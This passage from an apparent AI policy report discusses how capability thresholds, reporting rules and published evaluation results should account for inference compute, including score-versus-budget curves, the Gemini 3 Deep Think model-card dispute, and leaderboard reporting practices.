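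Ord considers a two-level threshold that would cover every model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and models above perhaps 10²⁴ if the developer had trained them further to make good use of long reasoning. This would target inference more precisely, but Ord warns that it would make the rules more complex and blur the clear line that makes thresholds useful. The distinction would probably also become less useful over time, because most leading models now reason at length and nearly all of them would be subject to the lower threshold.

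Ansari also examines 20 ways to govern inference directly, such as having cloud companies identify their customers and keep records of use. Commercial technology already supports 15 of them, but they count as ready only if the provider cooperates. Ansari finds none of the 20 adequate against a provider backed by a capable state. They are also much less effective when people run open-weight models on their own machines.

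For a closed model, such methods could help make a test budget meaningful. If the developer tested the model with 50 million tokens per task, the company hosting it could look for users who go far beyond that. A user could avoid notice by spreading independent attempts over many accounts, though one long piece of work would be harder to divide. OpenAI says it has had a rule of this kind since August 2026, which requires monitoring of all inference in which Astra uses tools. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for that inference.

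### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode of Google's Gemini 3 that uses much more inference compute, scored much higher than the ordinary version. Google released it without a separate model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Critics objected that such a large gain in capability should have come with a new safety report.

Noam Brown replied that a compute curve for the original model was missing. If Google had tested the original at a range of budgets and published the results, readers would already have known roughly what it could do with more compute. In the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, Brown asks all developers to evaluate models with curves of performance against compute and to revise their preparedness frameworks to account for "realistic high-compute use".

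Brown's answer is right if the new mode is the same model with a larger budget. Suppose a developer tested a model with up to 100 million tokens per task before release and found it safe across that range. A later mode that uses 20 million tokens per task falls within the range, so a regulator learns nothing new about the danger from its launch. If the original test stopped at 1 million tokens, the launch reveals a gap in the evidence. But that gap existed from the first release, since attackers could have built their own high-compute version.

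The critics have the better case if the developer also changed something else. Further training, a new way of combining parallel attempts or a better method of choosing the final answer could each move the curve, and the old results would no longer apply. Outsiders can't easily tell what changed unless the developer explains it, so a short report on each new mode would still be useful, even if it only states that the model is unchanged and the new budget is within the tested range.

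OpenAI's framework comes close to this rule. It requires a new assessment after a significant change in how the company deploys a model, such as a major new feature, if the existing capabilities report no longer reasonably applies. A report that plotted scores against inference budgets would still apply as budgets grew, while one with a single score at one budget would go out of date the first time the company offered a mode that used more compute.

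### Three designs for a reporting rule

Suppose a law requires developers to notify a regulator about any model that scores 60 or more on a test of hacking ability, but doesn't mention inference compute. If a model scores 52 with 1 million tokens and 60 with 10 million, there is no definite answer to whether the law applies to it.

If the law covers only scores that the developer has obtained, the developer can avoid it by stopping tests at 1 million tokens. If it covers any score the model could obtain, it needs a limit on how much compute counts. Without a limit, a model that scores 44 with 10 million tokens would also be reportable if its score kept rising by 8 points per tenfold increase in tokens, because it would reach 60 with a billion.

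There are at least three ways to write the rule properly. It could require the developer to report the score at a fixed budget, the lowest budget at which the model reaches a set score, or the full capability curve up to some maximum. The difference is clearest for models A and B from the earlier comparison, whose curves cross at about 2.7 million tokens.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score at 1 million tokens | 55 | 52 |
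| Score at 10 million tokens | 60 | 64 |
| Lowest budget that reaches 60 | 10 million | 4.6 million |
| Lowest budget that reaches 70 | 1 billion | 32 million |

An attacker who needs a score of 70 can get it from B with about a thirtieth of the compute that A needs, but a regulator who sees only the scores at 1 million tokens will worry slightly more about A.

A cutoff at a fixed budget is a monotone rule, since a higher score never removes the duty to report. A rule based on the lowest budget at which a model reaches the required score is also monotone, since needing less compute never removes the duty. If scores never fall as compute rises, the two rules cover the same models, because a model reaches 70 within 100 million tokens only if it scores at least 70 at 100 million. The results can differ when long reasoning lowers accuracy. For example, a model might peak at 71 with 10 million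 tokens and fall to 68 with 100 million. The rule based on the lowest budget would cover it, but a cutoff of 70 at 100 million tokens would miss it, even though an attacker could use the smaller budget.

Someone still has to decide how to use a full curve of scores at different token budgets. A sensible requirement is that a higher score at any budget should never remove the duty to report. A rule that requires a report if a model scores at least 50 at 1 million tokens or at least 70 at 100 million meets this requirement, but a rule based on the curve's steepness doesn't. Suppose developers must report any model that gains at least 10 points between 1 million and 10 million tokens. They would have to report a model that goes from 44 to 56 but not one that goes from 50 to 56, even though the second model scores higher at 1 million tokens and the same at 10 million.

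At $0.20 per million tokens, running 100 tasks with 10 million tokens each costs up to $200, and running them with 100 million each costs up to $2,000. To find the lowest budget that reaches a score of 70, the tester can run all the tasks side by side and stop when 70 have succeeded. This search costs most for the least worrying models. It would cost at most about $630 for model B, but model A doesn't reach 70 within 100 million tokens per task, so the tester would pay for the full runs and learn only that model A needs a larger budget.

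The lowest budget is also hard to estimate when the curve is nearly flat. A standard error of 2 points would give the score a 95% range of about ±4 points. For model B, which gains 12 points per tenfold increase in budget, the estimated budget would then be uncertain by a factor of about 2 in each direction. For model A, which gains 5 points, the factor would be 6. For a model that gains only 1 point, it would be more than 8,000, making the estimate useless.

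Measuring a curve of scores across budgets takes little more compute than measuring a single score at the largest budget, because the tester can read both from the same runs, as long as the agent would have worked the same way on a smaller budget.

Publishing a single score reveals less to competitors than publishing a curve of scores against inference compute, which also shows how well a model uses long runs and roughly what it costs to operate. For a released model, this is a weak reason to keep the curve secret, because any customer can buy access and measure it. Companies have more to protect before release, or when the results depend on agent software that they don't sell.

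There is a better reason to keep some results about dangerous abilities private. If a developer publishes the lowest budget at which a model can break into a network, attackers learn how much to spend. The developer could give this figure to the regulator in confidence and tell the public only whether the model crossed the capability threshold. OpenAI already allows itself to redact published test results to protect safety or intellectual property.

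A good hazard gate would combine two of the designs. The duty to report would depend on the best score at any budget up to a fixed maximum, so the trigger would be clear. The developer would also send the regulator the curve of score against budget from the same runs. This would take almost no extra work, and it would show how far below the maximum the danger starts and whether the score was still rising at the maximum.

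### What to publish with a score

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes test results report capability as a function of inference compute, state the protocol explicitly, and compare generations of models at matched budgets over a wide range. They consider this especially important when the results affect safety or policy.

Their own methods show how much detail a full statement of the protocol needs. Their token budgets exclude the tokens used by the models that grade the answers. They also limit each call to the model to 16,000 reasoning tokens, a number they chose because scores on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peak there. A reader who knew only that a run could use 10 million tokens would miss this second limit, which might hold a model back on problems that need one long chain of thought.

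They also report effort settings of "xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's. A limit on hours or turns can also make a score level off too early. To avoid one form of this, McFadyen and colleagues reran every attempt in which a single call to the model took longer than 90 minutes.

Using the same protocol for every model makes the comparison fair but may not show each model's best performance. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and describe their results as a lower bound. OpenAI's framework calls for the best available agent software, which suits a hazard gate but makes it harder to compare models that different companies tested. An evaluator with enough money could publish both a curve under the shared protocol and a single result from the strongest known set-up.

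Some leaderboards already publish cost or token use. ARC Prize shows the cost of each run alongside the score, Artificial Analysis publishes the number of tokens each model used, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard reports both. The TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro leaderboards set no token limit, so two entries may have used very different amounts of compute.

Developers' own announcements report budgets less consistently. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.5 gave the effort setting but no token counts. OpenAI promises in its framework to publish the scope of its safety testing for major releases, and the inference budget would be an obvious thing to include.

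Publishing token counts lets other people do analyses that the original tester did not. MIRI could estimate the trade-off between training and inference only because Artificial Analysis had published its token counts. MIRI used the same data to calculate how quickly the cost of reaching a given score on the firm's index falls as new models come out. The median fall was by a factor of 73 per year. The rate varied greatly between score levels, and the weighted average was a factor of 32,000 per year with all levels included but 27 without the lowest one. Even at the slowest of these rates, a cost in dollars is out of date within months, so a published curve needs a date and token counts as well as the price.
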